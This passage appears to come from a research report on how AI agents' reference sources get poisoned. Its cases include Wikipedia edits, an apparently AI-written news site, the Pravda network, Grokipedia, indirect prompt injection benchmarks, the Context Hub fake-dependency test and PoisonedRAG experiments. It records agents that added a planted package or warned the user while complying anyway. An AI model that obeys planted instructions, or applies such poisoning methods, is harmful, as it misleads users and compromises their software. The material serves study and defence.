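If poisoning means deliberately changing a source so that AI systems give the answers one wants, accurate edits can be poisoning. Brazilek and colleagues present Wikipedia editing as a practical and cheap way for advocacy groups to influence AI systems, and suggest that several hundred well-placed edits would have more effect than 125. A group that followed this suggestion would be poisoning Wikipedia under this definition, even if all its edits were accurate.

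That verdict seems too harsh for the existing edits, which are closer to open advocacy. The group has a public name and an obvious purpose, and other Wikipedia editors can shorten or remove what it adds.

Even open advocacy can distort an agent's answer. If Wikipedia's article on the African Development Bank is short, a passage on the bank's financing of intensive animal farming could make up much of what an agent reports about the bank. Wikipedia addresses this with its neutrality policy, under which editors should give each viewpoint space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. An editor can apply that test to an article without guessing anyone's motives.

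The same questions would arise if an AI safety group added every documented incident to the articles on AI companies, or if an industry group added every safety award. Either set of additions could be accurate and would still change what an agent learns about the companies.

### A news site written largely by AI

The Wire by Acutus, a news site, hid who was behind it. It published 94 articles between December 29, 2025 and late April 2026, and named no owner, editors or reporters. Its subjects ranged from pharmacy reform to Senate races, and about 15% of the articles were about AI.

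Johnston investigated the site for Model Republic, which published his article, *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, on April 24, 2026. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* identifies him as executive director of The Midas Project, an AI safety nonprofit. He is therefore a party to the AI policy debate, and he writes that the political network he describes has also targeted him.

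Johnston began with an email in which a reporter called Michael Chen had asked Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI advocacy group Encode, for written answers about an AI bill in Tennessee. Johnston could find no such reporter at the site. He ran all 94 articles through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, which classified 69% as fully AI-generated and 28% as partly so. Such programs can be wrong, but the site's publicly visible code supported the result, as it contained a button for generating a story draft and fields for an "AI interviewer". The site's records also showed that the operators had published 42 of the articles after the site's own automated review marked them as needing revision.

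The site's coverage of AI was one-sided. It cast doubt on Anthropic, criticised both Republican and Democratic states for regulating AI, and blamed the rhetoric of journalists and grassroots organisers for violence against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. One article concerned John Sherman, a broadcaster and AI safety advocate who had suggested on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood AI's risks. It named the clients of his separate video business and reported that the site had asked them whether they would keep working with him. Chen also wrote to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. PauseAI complains in *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* that the site described safety advocates as engaged in "anti-technology extremism".

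An article like the one about Sherman can mislead through its choice of target, even if every sentence is accurate. But the site also described its work as independent reporting by experts and sent people interview requests from a reporter who almost certainly did not exist.

Johnston also found signs that the operators wanted AI systems to read the site. They gave AI companies' crawlers (programs that collect web pages) broad permission to copy it, and added a file for language models that described the site as independent journalism. They also licensed the articles for anyone to republish. If other sites had republished them, an agent might have mistaken copies of one article for separate sources that agreed.

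There is no public evidence that any AI system has cited The Wire by Acutus. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) calls the site a dismal failure, with almost no traffic. In August it was still online but had published nothing since the investigation. Agents may still have read it, since they can retrieve pages that hardly anyone visits. The case documents an attempt to influence the debate over AI policy, but no measured effect on AI answers.

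Good circumstantial evidence suggests that the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs was involved with the site, although Johnston did not find a record of ownership. Only four posts on X linked to the site, and Novus's president, Patrick Hynes, had written or reposted two of them. One article on the site quoted him as an expert on housing policy without mentioning any connection, and many others favoured the interests of Novus's clients. Johnston's article contains no reply from Hynes.

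The link from Novus to the super PAC Leading the Future is weaker. Novus lists the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client, and that firm's chief executive co-founded the super PAC, a $125 million political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Its main backers are OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Johnston inferred that the super PAC appeared to be funding the site. Sharing a consultant does not show who ordered an article, and Landymore, in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, called the links to OpenAI circumstantial and "not a smoking gun".

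Leading the Future then partly confirmed the connection. In a reply quoted by Obsolete, it said that it had not known about or used the site, that a vendor appeared to have used it without its knowledge, and that it had stopped working with the vendor. This connects the site to a contractor of the super PAC, but it is still unclear which articles the contractor wanted and who knew about them. Obsolete also states that Build American AI, the super PAC's sister organisation, was paying the contractor, but neither Johnston's report nor the reply establishes this.

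OpenAI's involvement remains unproven. The company said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had given no money to any super PAC, that it did not direct Leading the Future, and that Brockman's donations were personal. It added that groups should not use astroturfing (passing off a paid campaign as a grassroots one). But according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, Build American AI's director, Nathan Leamer, had told a reporter in May that OpenAI was one of his four funders and that the corporate funders "all have a say". A spokesperson for Leading the Future denied that OpenAI had ever funded it or its affiliates. None of these statements shows that OpenAI knew about the news site.

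### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, which supports the Russian government, works on a far larger scale. It has about 150 websites, which mostly republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, put the network's output at more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, as reported in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The network depends on repetition, but it is not a pure case of biased coverage because many of its claims are false.

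Few people read the sites directly. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them. This is one reason researchers suspect that the network is aimed at AI systems, a tactic known as "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). Another is a remark by John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, who told a conference there that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that the idea was circulating among Russian propagandists, but not that the tactic works.

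In March 2025, the Finnish company CheckFirst and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab reported that Wikipedia also contained about 1,900 links to the Pravda network's sites, across 44 language editions. Some editors may have added them in good faith, mistaking the sites for ordinary news outlets, but each link still makes a Pravda site look like a source that Wikipedia's editors have accepted.

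NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, has produced the most widely quoted figures on Russian propaganda in chatbots' answers. In 2024, it first tested ten chatbots on 19 false stories from a Russian network whose sites posed as American local newspapers. Across nearly 600 prompts, the chatbots repeated the stories about a third of the time, according to The Independent's *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns*. It then tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories spread by a different Russian network, Pravda. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the chatbots repeated these stories 33% of the time. Seven of the ten cited Pravda articles directly, according to Nukta.

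Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reached a much lower figure. The study appeared in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, although its authors work at universities in Britain and Switzerland. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned broad claims that major news outlets had already debunked, and five matched details that appeared only in Pravda stories. The researchers asked every question four times per chatbot in Manchester and four times in Bern:

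13 questions × 4 chatbots × 2 cities × 4 repeats = 416 answers

Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four answers did both, using a Pravda link to support the claim, which is a success rate of about 1%. If a citation is a rough sign of exposure, 8% of answers were exposed, and 12% of those (4 of 34) used a Pravda link to support the false claim. The true exposure may be higher, because a chatbot can read a page without citing it.

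Of the 30 answers that cited Pravda without using it to support the claim, about a third presented its articles as one side of "conflicting reports". Only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

Evidence from 2026 is more limited. EU DisinfoLab's *AI Disinfo Hub* summarises a study published in July by the Berlin research centre Agora Digitale Transformation, which put 675 news queries to five AI systems in Germany. Claude cited Pravda sites several times. The summary gives no rate and does not state whether Claude repeated false claims or warned against them. The researchers also found that Claude, Gemini and Google's search summaries relied more on government and civil society sources than ChatGPT and Perplexity did. This could matter for questions about AI policy, on which many civil society groups campaign.

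| Audit | How the questions were chosen | Repeated false claims | Cited Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false stories spread by Pravda | 33% of answers | 7 of 10 chatbots |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions, some narrow and some broad | 5% of answers | 8% of answers |
| Agora Digitale Transformation, July 2026 | 675 queries about the news | No rate given | Claude, several times |

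### Why the rates differ

The gap between 33% and 5% comes at least partly from the questions. About two thirds of NewsGuard's prompts were designed to provoke a falsehood or presented one as fact, according to Al Jazeera's opinion article *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*. Such prompts can show how a chatbot behaves when a user already believes a false story or wants help spreading it, but the results will overstate how often an ordinary user encounters a false story.

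Scoring also affected the results. The same article criticizes NewsGuard for counting answers as disinformation even when they included a warning that the claim was unverified. Alyukov and colleagues make a similar criticism, and add that nobody can rescore NewsGuard's answers because it did not publish its full set of prompts. The two audits also covered different chatbots. NewsGuard included several smaller ones, and results can vary considerably between products. In the later study, Gemini supported the false claim in 13.5% of its answers, accounting for 14 of the 21 such cases.

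The 5% figure comes from a small sample of thirteen questions, and repeating them helped little because most of the chatbots gave nearly the same answer each time. The figure also depends on the mix of questions. All 34 citations of Pravda came from the ten narrow questions, which produced 320 answers, so the rate was 11% on those and zero on the three broad ones. A study with a larger share of broad questions would have reported a lower overall rate for the same chatbots.

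None of the audits estimates how often people come across Pravda's claims in normal use. In November 2025, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) published an informal retest in which no Pravda sources appeared, and ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the stories NewsGuard had used. But the retest also asked too few questions to establish a rate. AI companies could estimate one from their records of real conversations, and Alyukov and colleagues ask them to publish such data in aggregate.

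A chatbot can also repeat a claim that Pravda spread without having got it from Pravda. The network mostly copies other outlets, so the chatbot may have found the claim in Russian state media, learned it in training, or agreed with a leading question. In the April 2025 study, 17 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim did not use a Pravda link as support. The audits are therefore better evidence of how often chatbots repeat these claims than of the network's own effect.

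### Gaps in coverage

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda sites should have turned up across all kinds of questions. Instead, the sites turned up where established news outlets had written little and the chatbots found nothing better, such as on specific claims about biological laboratories in Armenia.

This is good evidence against the idea that Pravda has changed what models believe in general. It is weaker evidence against manipulation at the search step, because someone who floods the web with pages for search systems to find would also expect to succeed mainly where there is little competition, as the formula for k passages implies. The gap in coverage and the campaign can both contribute to the same bad answer. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, an investigation for the think tank ISD, notes that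 earlier research found hostile states possibly targeting data voids for this purpose. Lawfare describes how a story can spread through fringe outlets until AI systems that summarise the web accidentally reinforce it. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create data voids artificially.

Removing Pravda's sites from search results would leave the gap open for the next unreliable source, while a good article on the laboratories would help against all such sources. Alyukov and colleagues recommend that search engines warn the chatbot when a query concerns one of these gaps, and that they work with news organisations to fill gaps in advance.

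Gaps in coverage are probably common in AI policy. Thousands of outlets covered the war in Ukraine, but few will report on a committee amendment to a state AI bill, so a handful of pages could make up most of what an agent finds about it. The Tennessee bill that "Michael Chen" asked about may have had similarly little coverage. The official text won't help with questions such as who supports a bill, what it would cost or how a company has behaved, and most of the available commentary on these may come from people with a stake in the answer.

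### Grokipedia

A single organisation can choose what an encyclopedia includes on every subject. Elon Musk's AI company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia. xAI's Grok model writes the articles, and readers can suggest changes but cannot make them directly.

Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, compared nearly all of Grokipedia's articles at the time with their Wikipedia counterparts. Much of Grokipedia's text closely followed Wikipedia's, but its articles tended to be much longer. The two encyclopedias differed most on elected officials and controversial topics. Grokipedia also cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable or have blacklisted, with dozens of citations to the white supremacist forum Stormfront and the conspiracy site Infowars.

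These measurements show that Grokipedia's choices differ from Wikipedia's, but not that each difference is an error. Using Wikipedia's ratings as the standard also assumes that Wikipedia's judgement is sound, which is part of what Musk disputes. The citations to Stormfront are harder to defend by any standard. This is not poisoning in the ordinary sense, because xAI publishes Grokipedia under its own name. The risk is that an agent finds only Grokipedia, or treats Grokipedia and Wikipedia as two independent sources that agree when Grokipedia has largely copied Wikipedia.

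Chatbots from other companies cite Grokipedia. In January 2026, The Guardian asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 more than a dozen questions, and the model cited Grokipedia nine times. The citations appeared in answers about fairly obscure subjects, such as Iranian organisations and the career of a British historian. The model did not cite Grokipedia when asked about subjects on which the site's falsehoods were already well known. The test was small and journalists chose the questions, so it doesn't show how often the model cites Grokipedia in general, but the pattern resembles the one for Pravda.

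xAI, which publishes Grokipedia, also builds frontier models, so it has a direct interest in how the encyclopedia covers AI regulation, safety incidents and rival developers. Triedman and Mantzarlis did not examine articles on those topics separately. A useful comparison would check which incidents and criticisms each encyclopedia includes for xAI and for its competitors.

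## Instructions hidden in reference documents

A reference page can mislead an agent about a subject with false or one-sided content. It can also contain injected instructions meant to change what the agent does with the page. These instructions can succeed because a language model receives commands and information as a single sequence of text.

Markers in that text show where the retrieved passages begin, and developers train their models to treat those passages as information. But this training isn't fully reliable, and a model may still follow an instruction that is worded or placed in an unfamiliar way. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) attributes this weakness to the lack of a reliable way to separate instructions from data.

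Database software once had a similar problem, when attackers typed commands into web forms that asked for a name. Programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never interprets a name as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation, and it would be hard to add one without making agents less useful, because people often want an agent to act on what it reads, such as when they ask it to fill in a form according to the official guidance.

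Greshake and co-authors described this kind of attack in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023) and called it indirect prompt injection. It is indirect because the attacker leaves text where the model will read it instead of talking to the model. They demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing chatbot, among other systems.

### How often current models give way

Models have become much more resistant since then, but none is immune. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

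The largest independent evidence comes from a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Every model failed at least some of the time, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, up to August 2026, according to the AI developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

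Such rates depend heavily on which attacks the tester counts. The competition's 0.5% for Opus 4.5 includes every weak attempt by participants. On another Gray Swan benchmark, a single "very strong" attack succeeded against the same model 4.7% of the time, and an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

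Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives more recent figures. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks from its competitions that had worked on several models, and replayed them in 37 scenarios involving coding, tool use and operating a computer. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, the rate was 4.8% for Claude Opus 5, 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. Anthropic chose what to publish, but it left out models that contestants had targeted directly, since their results would have looked worse.

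Testing against a fixed set of old attacks can make a model look safer than it is, so Gray Swan also trains an automated attacker, Shade, which refines its attempts. Anthropic reports that the strongest version of Shade succeeded in 57% of its attempts against Fable 5.1 in coding tasks, and at least once in 38 of 40 scenarios. Additional checks on what the model reads cut its success rate to 13%, but Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios. This is a severe test, because Shade had trained on the same 40 scenarios and had 200 attempts at each.

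All of Shade's successes in that test were against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's software passes a request to Opus 4.8 when a filter flags it as possible hacking, which happened to about 64% of requests. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This result is encouraging, but the filter may have diverted the most dangerous requests, so it doesn't show that Fable 5.1 would have resisted those. Passing requests to another model also means that a product's resistance to attack can depend on a model its user did not choose.

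For a reference source, the number of readers matters as well as the number of attempts. If a planted instruction sways an agent with probability p each time an agent reads the page, and agents read it N times, then

expected number of swayed answers = p × N

At a rate of 0.1%, 10,000 readings would produce about ten swayed answers. This estimate is rough because the 0.1% is an average over many attacks, and a particular text might fail against a given model every time or work far more often.

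### The Context Hub test

The computer scientist Andrew Ng launched Context Hub, a reference source for coding agents. It holds more than 1,000 documents on how to use programming interfaces. Contributors submit documents, maintainers merge them into the collection, and agents fetch them through an MCP server.

In March 2026, the developer Mickey Shmueli tested what could happen if Context Hub's maintainers merged a poisoned document. He describes the results in LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*. LAP is his competing product, which generates documentation from official specifications and accepts no community contributions. He therefore has an interest in making Context Hub look unsafe, and he discloses this.

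Shmueli wrote two altered guides, one for Stripe Checkout, a widely used payment service, and one for Plaid Link, a less familiar service for connecting bank accounts. Each guide listed a nonexistent software package as a required part of the setup. It also included an instruction to record the package in the project's settings file, which coding agents read for a project's rules. He served the guides to the agents from his own computer through Context Hub's software, in the same form as genuine documents, and submitted nothing to the public collection.

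He ran three Claude models at four levels of effort, ten times for each combination:

3 models × 4 effort levels × 10 runs × 2 guides = 240 runs

Each run started with a clean project. A script then searched the files for the fake package's name.

| Model | Added the fake dependency | Changed the settings file | Warned the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 80 of 80 | 71 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Sonnet | 35 of 80 | 46 of 80 | 38 of 80 |
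| Opus | 0 of 80 | 15 of 80 | 39 of 80 |

A dependency is a package of outside code that a project needs in order to run. If someone had published malicious code under the fake name, a developer who installed the project's dependencies would have run it. Haiku, the smallest of the three models, added the package every time and never mentioned anything unusual.

Opus never added the dependency in 80 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%, and two guides are a small sample of what an attacker might write. Opus did change the settings file in 15 of the 40 runs with the Stripe guide, but in none with the Plaid guide. Shmueli suggests that a fake package seems more plausible among the many real ones for Stripe. But the guides also differed in structure, so the test can't separate the two explanations.

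The settings file's contents outlast the task. Developers normally share the file with the code, and an agent that opens the project a month later will read the line as a rule from the project's owners. Nothing will show that the line came from an outside document. An agent that researches policy could spread an error in the same way if it saved a planted line in its long-term notes.

The test also made compliance easy. The user told the agent which guide to fetch, so exposure was certain, and the results measure only what the agent did after fetching it. The operator had told the agent to follow the setup steps in the documentation, so an agent that installed the package was doing what its operator had asked, and it could not tell from the guide alone that the package was fake. Runs without that instruction would have shown how much it contributed. Anthropic has also released newer versions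 of Opus and Sonnet since March.

Shmueli did not test whether the maintainers would have merged his guides. He reports that they were merging documents quickly while several proposed security fixes had received no review. SC Media's *New Context Hub service potentially exploitable in AI supply chain attacks* notes, however, that he told The Register he couldn't be certain what happened internally. Someone else had filed a detailed vulnerability report on March 12. According to Shmueli, the maintainers assigned it to a team member but did not respond publicly, and the software had no fix when he finished testing on March 23.

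### When a warning is not a refusal

Sonnet warned about the fake package in almost half of its runs, but Shmueli found sessions in which it warned the user and added the dependency anyway.

Shmueli's published counts confirm that something similar happened with the settings file. At the lowest effort level with the Plaid guide, Sonnet changed the file in seven of ten runs and warned the user in four. Those add up to eleven, so at least one run included both. The same arithmetic across every combination of guide and effort level gives at least four such runs in total. The counts for the dependency never add up to more than ten, so readers have to rely on his account of the sessions for that overlap.

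An agent can add an unfamiliar package to a file and still warn the user about it, because it edits the file with a tool call and writes its message to the user later. It may notice the problem only when it summarises its work, and mentioning it does not undo the edit. If another program uses the file and nobody reads the message, the warning has no effect.

Khodayari and colleagues found the same behaviour, though much less often, when they asked models to summarise web pages that contained injected instructions. The models pointed out the instruction in 838 runs and followed it anyway in six of these. In one case, a model switched to German as the page had told it to. The rate may have been lower because those instructions had nothing to do with the task, whereas Shmueli's agents had to install a package as part of theirs.

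A warning is still useful to someone using an agent to research policy, because it gives them a reason to open the source. But an answer can criticise a page as promotional and still adopt its recommendation, so a tester who wants to know whether a model resisted has to check what the model did or concluded.

### The Context7 flaw

Context7, run by Upstash, also supplies documentation to coding assistants through an MCP server. It has been downloaded more than eight million times, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*. Researchers at Noma Security discovered that the server passed on unfiltered custom rules from the people who registered software libraries. An attacker could have used these rules to make an assistant steal credentials or delete files.

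Noma reported the flaw on February 18, 2026. Upstash accepted the findings within a day and had a fix in place by February 23, and the flaw became public on March 5, according to MCPProxy's *ContextCrush, DockerDash, and the Death of Trusted MCP Servers* (2026). The security vendor PointGuard AI noted that nobody had confirmed a real attack at the time of disclosure.

Infosecurity Magazine called the flaw critical, but VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* rates it medium, at 6.4 out of 10. VulnCheck scored the potential damage as none for the Context7 server itself and high for the systems connected to it. As NHIMG, a group that publishes on the security of machine identities, points out, the server could only look things up. The danger came from what the assistants could do with the text afterwards. An operator can't judge the risk of a read-only reference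 source without considering which tools its agents have.

### What people have planted on the public web

Researchers used Context Hub and Context7 to show what an injected instruction could do. Khodayari and colleagues looked for instructions that people had already put on the web. They searched about half of a large public web archive from October 2025, covering 1.2 billion addresses, for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases. They added results from two search engines that index internet-connected machines, then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials, news articles and other innocent uses.

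This left 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. In the web archive alone, which gives the better estimate of how common these instructions are, 9,676 pages contained one, or about eight in a million. The true number is higher, because the search could miss disguised wording and most languages other than English, and the archive contains little social media.

| Apparent aim | Instructions | Hosts |
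|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce junk | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 |

The numbers add up to more than 15,387 because some instructions had several aims. Many were defensive, written by website owners who did not want AI systems to copy their pages. The promotional ones most resemble poisoning a reference source. They include 542 instructions meant to make the model cite the page as an authority, nearly all on a single website.

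Site operators had placed 78% of the instructions. Another 20% were in material that other organisations had posted on a platform, such as job advertisements, and only 1.4% were in comments and similar contributions from users. The small share from users gives some reassurance about open encyclopedias, although the survey did not examine them separately. The operators' role also helps explain why the instructions last, because a site owner has no reason to delete a line they wrote, whereas a Wikipedia editor who notices one can remove it. Two thirds of the affected pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injected instruction then.

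The researchers tested 100 of the instructions on 13 models in four page formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 3.9%, when the models received plain text, and it reached 8% for small models. The rate was 1.1% when the models received the page's full HTML code.

Part of that difference is misleading, because the HTML was so long that the models failed to produce a usable answer in a fifth of those runs. But the rate was also 1.1% for a compact snapshot that kept the page's structure and rarely led to such failures. Structure probably does help, since it can show a model that a line is invisible to human readers, a clue that plain-text copies of reference pages can remove.

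Google also searched the same web archive and published the results in April 2026. It found mostly pranks, search engine promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away. It also found a few attempts to steal data or delete files, but these looked more like experiments than working attacks. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no counts, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands.

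The security company Forcepoint conducted a survey similar to Google's, and neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of their cases. On this evidence, injected instructions on the open web are rare and mostly crude. The surveys are much less informative about a careful attempt against one specialist source, because it might use none of the usual phrases and appear on only one page.

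### Directives in safety and policy sources

These tests and surveys mostly concerned coding, computer use and ordinary web pages. How far their findings apply to sources about AI safety and policy has to be inferred, because those sources, unusually, consist largely of statements about what somebody ought to do. Statutes specify what developers must report, standards specify how companies should test their systems, and safety researchers recommend precautions. An agent that ignored every sentence phrased as a directive would leave most of this content out of its summary.

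Checking whom a sentence addresses helps an agent spot hidden instructions. The RAISE Act's 72-hour deadline applies to AI developers, so an agent answering a question about it should describe the duty and has no reason to carry it out. A line in the same document that addressed the AI system reading it would be suspicious.

This distinction is less useful in sources about how AI systems should behave. A developer's published principles for its models contain many rules for AI systems, and the SaferAgenticAI server provides safety criteria for coding assistants to apply. Google's survey looked for injections by having a model judge whether a suspicious passage seemed out of place in its document. A planted rule for AI systems would seem far less out of place among many genuine ones.

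An agent can also consider whether its user wanted the action. Someone who asks about a reporting deadline has not asked the agent to send an email, even if the page tells the agent to send one. But this won't help with instructions about the answer itself, such as which source to prefer or which objection to leave out, because the agent has to make those choices anyway and the user has usually left them to the agent.

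Separating commands from information also doesn't help when the user has told the agent to follow a document. Suppose a company asks an agent to write an incident procedure from a compliance guide that someone has altered to name the wrong office. The altered sentence is both an instruction and a false statement, like the fake dependency in Shmueli's guides. Even a model that separated commands from information perfectly could repeat the error. To avoid it, the agent would have to compare the guide with the statute.

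The resistance figures probably carry over poorly to policy research for a related reason. Gray Swan's benchmark counts irreversible harmful actions, such as leaking private data or sending money. An agent that can only search and write can't do most of these things, but it can follow a page's instruction to tone down a criticism. A model trained to refuse dangerous actions might not recognise such a mild instruction as an attack. The summarising test by Khodayari and colleagues is closer to policy research, but many of the instructions in their collection were for something conspicuous, such as random numbers, which would be much easier to spot than an objection missing from a policy summary.

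Safety sources also discuss injected instructions and quote them. Google found that most of its initial matches for injected instructions came from research papers, security articles and teaching material. An agent reading an encyclopedia article on prompt injection needs to explain the quoted commands without obeying them. A filter that deleted the commands would remove part of what the user wanted to know.

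## Experiments that plant false documents in a fixed collection

Researchers add false documents to a fixed collection, then ask questions to which those documents give wrong answers. This measures how well false statements work without any injected instruction.

Each experiment tests whether the search step retrieves the planted text and whether the model then follows it over the other documents it reads. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition, and its comparisons show that a text can meet one without the other. Texts that closely matched the question but contained no claim took all of the top five search results, yet the model gave the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. Persuasive false texts not adapted to the search step took about half of the top five places and succeeded 69% of the time. Texts built for both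 conditions took 96% of the places and succeeded 97% of the time.

### Five planted texts among millions

The attack in that last comparison is also called PoisonedRAG. The paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, and later researchers often use the attack as a baseline. Zou and colleagues ran it on three standard collections: Natural Questions (2.7 million passages from Wikipedia), HotpotQA (5.2 million, also from Wikipedia) and MS MARCO (8.8 million from web pages).

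The researchers chose 100 questions with short factual answers from each collection and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each. They planted five texts per question and gave the top five search results to eight models, including PaLM 2, GPT-4 and several versions of LLaMA 2 and Vicuna. In the harder version of the test, where the attacker could not see the collection, the search system or the model, the attack succeeded on 88% to 99% of questions, depending on the model and the collection. With nothing planted, the standard system answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly.

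These rates may be slightly too high. The scoring program counted any answer that contained the attacker's phrase, even one that mentioned the phrase only to reject it. When the researchers read the answers, GPT-4's rate on Natural Questions was 92% rather than 97%.

Five texts in 2.7 million is about two in a million, which makes the attack sound extraordinary. But the model reads only k passages. If there are N planted texts for a question and the search step ranks them all above the genuine ones, then

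planted share of what the model reads = min(N, k) / k

On HotpotQA, the five planted texts made up 100% of the retrieved texts (k = 5), so the model had only its own memory to weigh against the planted answer. A single planted text would have made up 20%. The headline rate therefore mostly shows what a model does when nearly all its evidence is false, and is much weaker evidence of how it chooses between sources that disagree.

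Zou and colleagues also raised k, the number of passages retrieved for each question, to 50. Planted texts then made up only about a tenth of what the model read, but the attack still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions. Most of the other 45 passages probably didn't answer the question, so they wouldn't have contradicted the five planted ones.

The size of the collection had little effect on the attack's success. With all of English Wikipedia cut into 21 million passages, the attack succeeded on 95% of the Natural Questions set. A simple agent that could search several times was harder to mislead, but it still gave the attacker's answer on 52% to 72% of questions.

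The damage was also limited to the targeted questions. When the researchers asked 1,000 questions they had not targeted, planted texts appeared in the search results for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers. An operator who spot-checked the system with those questions would have found nothing wrong.

### Correct texts as competition

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, objected that planting five texts per question is unrealistic. For most of the 50 questions they examined from Natural Questions, fewer than three of the top five passages supported the correct answer. Five planted texts would always outnumber the correct ones. They designed an attack that plants only one text per question. In tests on three collections, it succeeded more often than four earlier attacks. A majority of genuine passages therefore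 does not reliably protect against poisoning. A single text is also easier to plant than five and harder for reviewers to notice.

Several of the same researchers also compared 13 attacks in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025). When they ran PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded 62% of the time. The original figure was 97% with PaLM 2, which is no longer available, and they think the change of model probably explains the gap. They then added more texts containing the correct answer to the collection, first a moderate number and then a large one.

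| Natural Questions collection | PoisonedRAG succeeded | System answered correctly despite PoisonedRAG | Best single-text design succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 27% | 88% |
| More correct texts | 11% | 65% | 50% |
| Many more correct texts | 3% | 89% | 20% |

The extra texts helped at both steps. They pushed planted texts out of the top five, and they gave the model more evidence against any that remained. The attack designed to work with one text held up better, but the last column overstates what a single text can do. The benchmark measures retrieval with the F1 score, which combines P, the share of retrieved texts that are planted, and R, the share of planted texts that the system retrieves:

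F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

With one planted text per question and five places, P can be at most 1/5 and R at most 1, so F1 cannot exceed 0.33. The benchmark reports an F1 of 0.95 for this attack on the original collection, which implies that the researchers planted several texts per question.

In the same benchmark, attacks worked less well in conversations, where the system rewrote each question using the earlier dialogue and so searched for something slightly different from what the attacker had prepared for. They also worked less well on a system that searches only when it needs to, because a model that doesn't search can't read a planted text. Skipping searches would help least with questions about recent changes in the law, which the model would need to look up.

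### The search step

Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, tested which design choices matter most. They ran every combination of the following settings on 100 pairs of similar questions from HotpotQA and MS MARCO:

2 collections × 3 search methods × 3 values of k × 3 database arrangements × 2 passage lengths × 2 overlaps × 2 models = 432 configurations

The search methods were embedding search; keyword search, which looks for the question's words; and graph search, which follows connections between related documents. Compared with keyword search, exposure was on average 17 percentage points lower with graph search and 4 points lower with embedding search. Raising k from 2 to 5 increased exposure by 9 points. The researchers had written the planted passages to share many words with the question, so keyword search was likely to do worst. Another attack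 might produce a different ranking.

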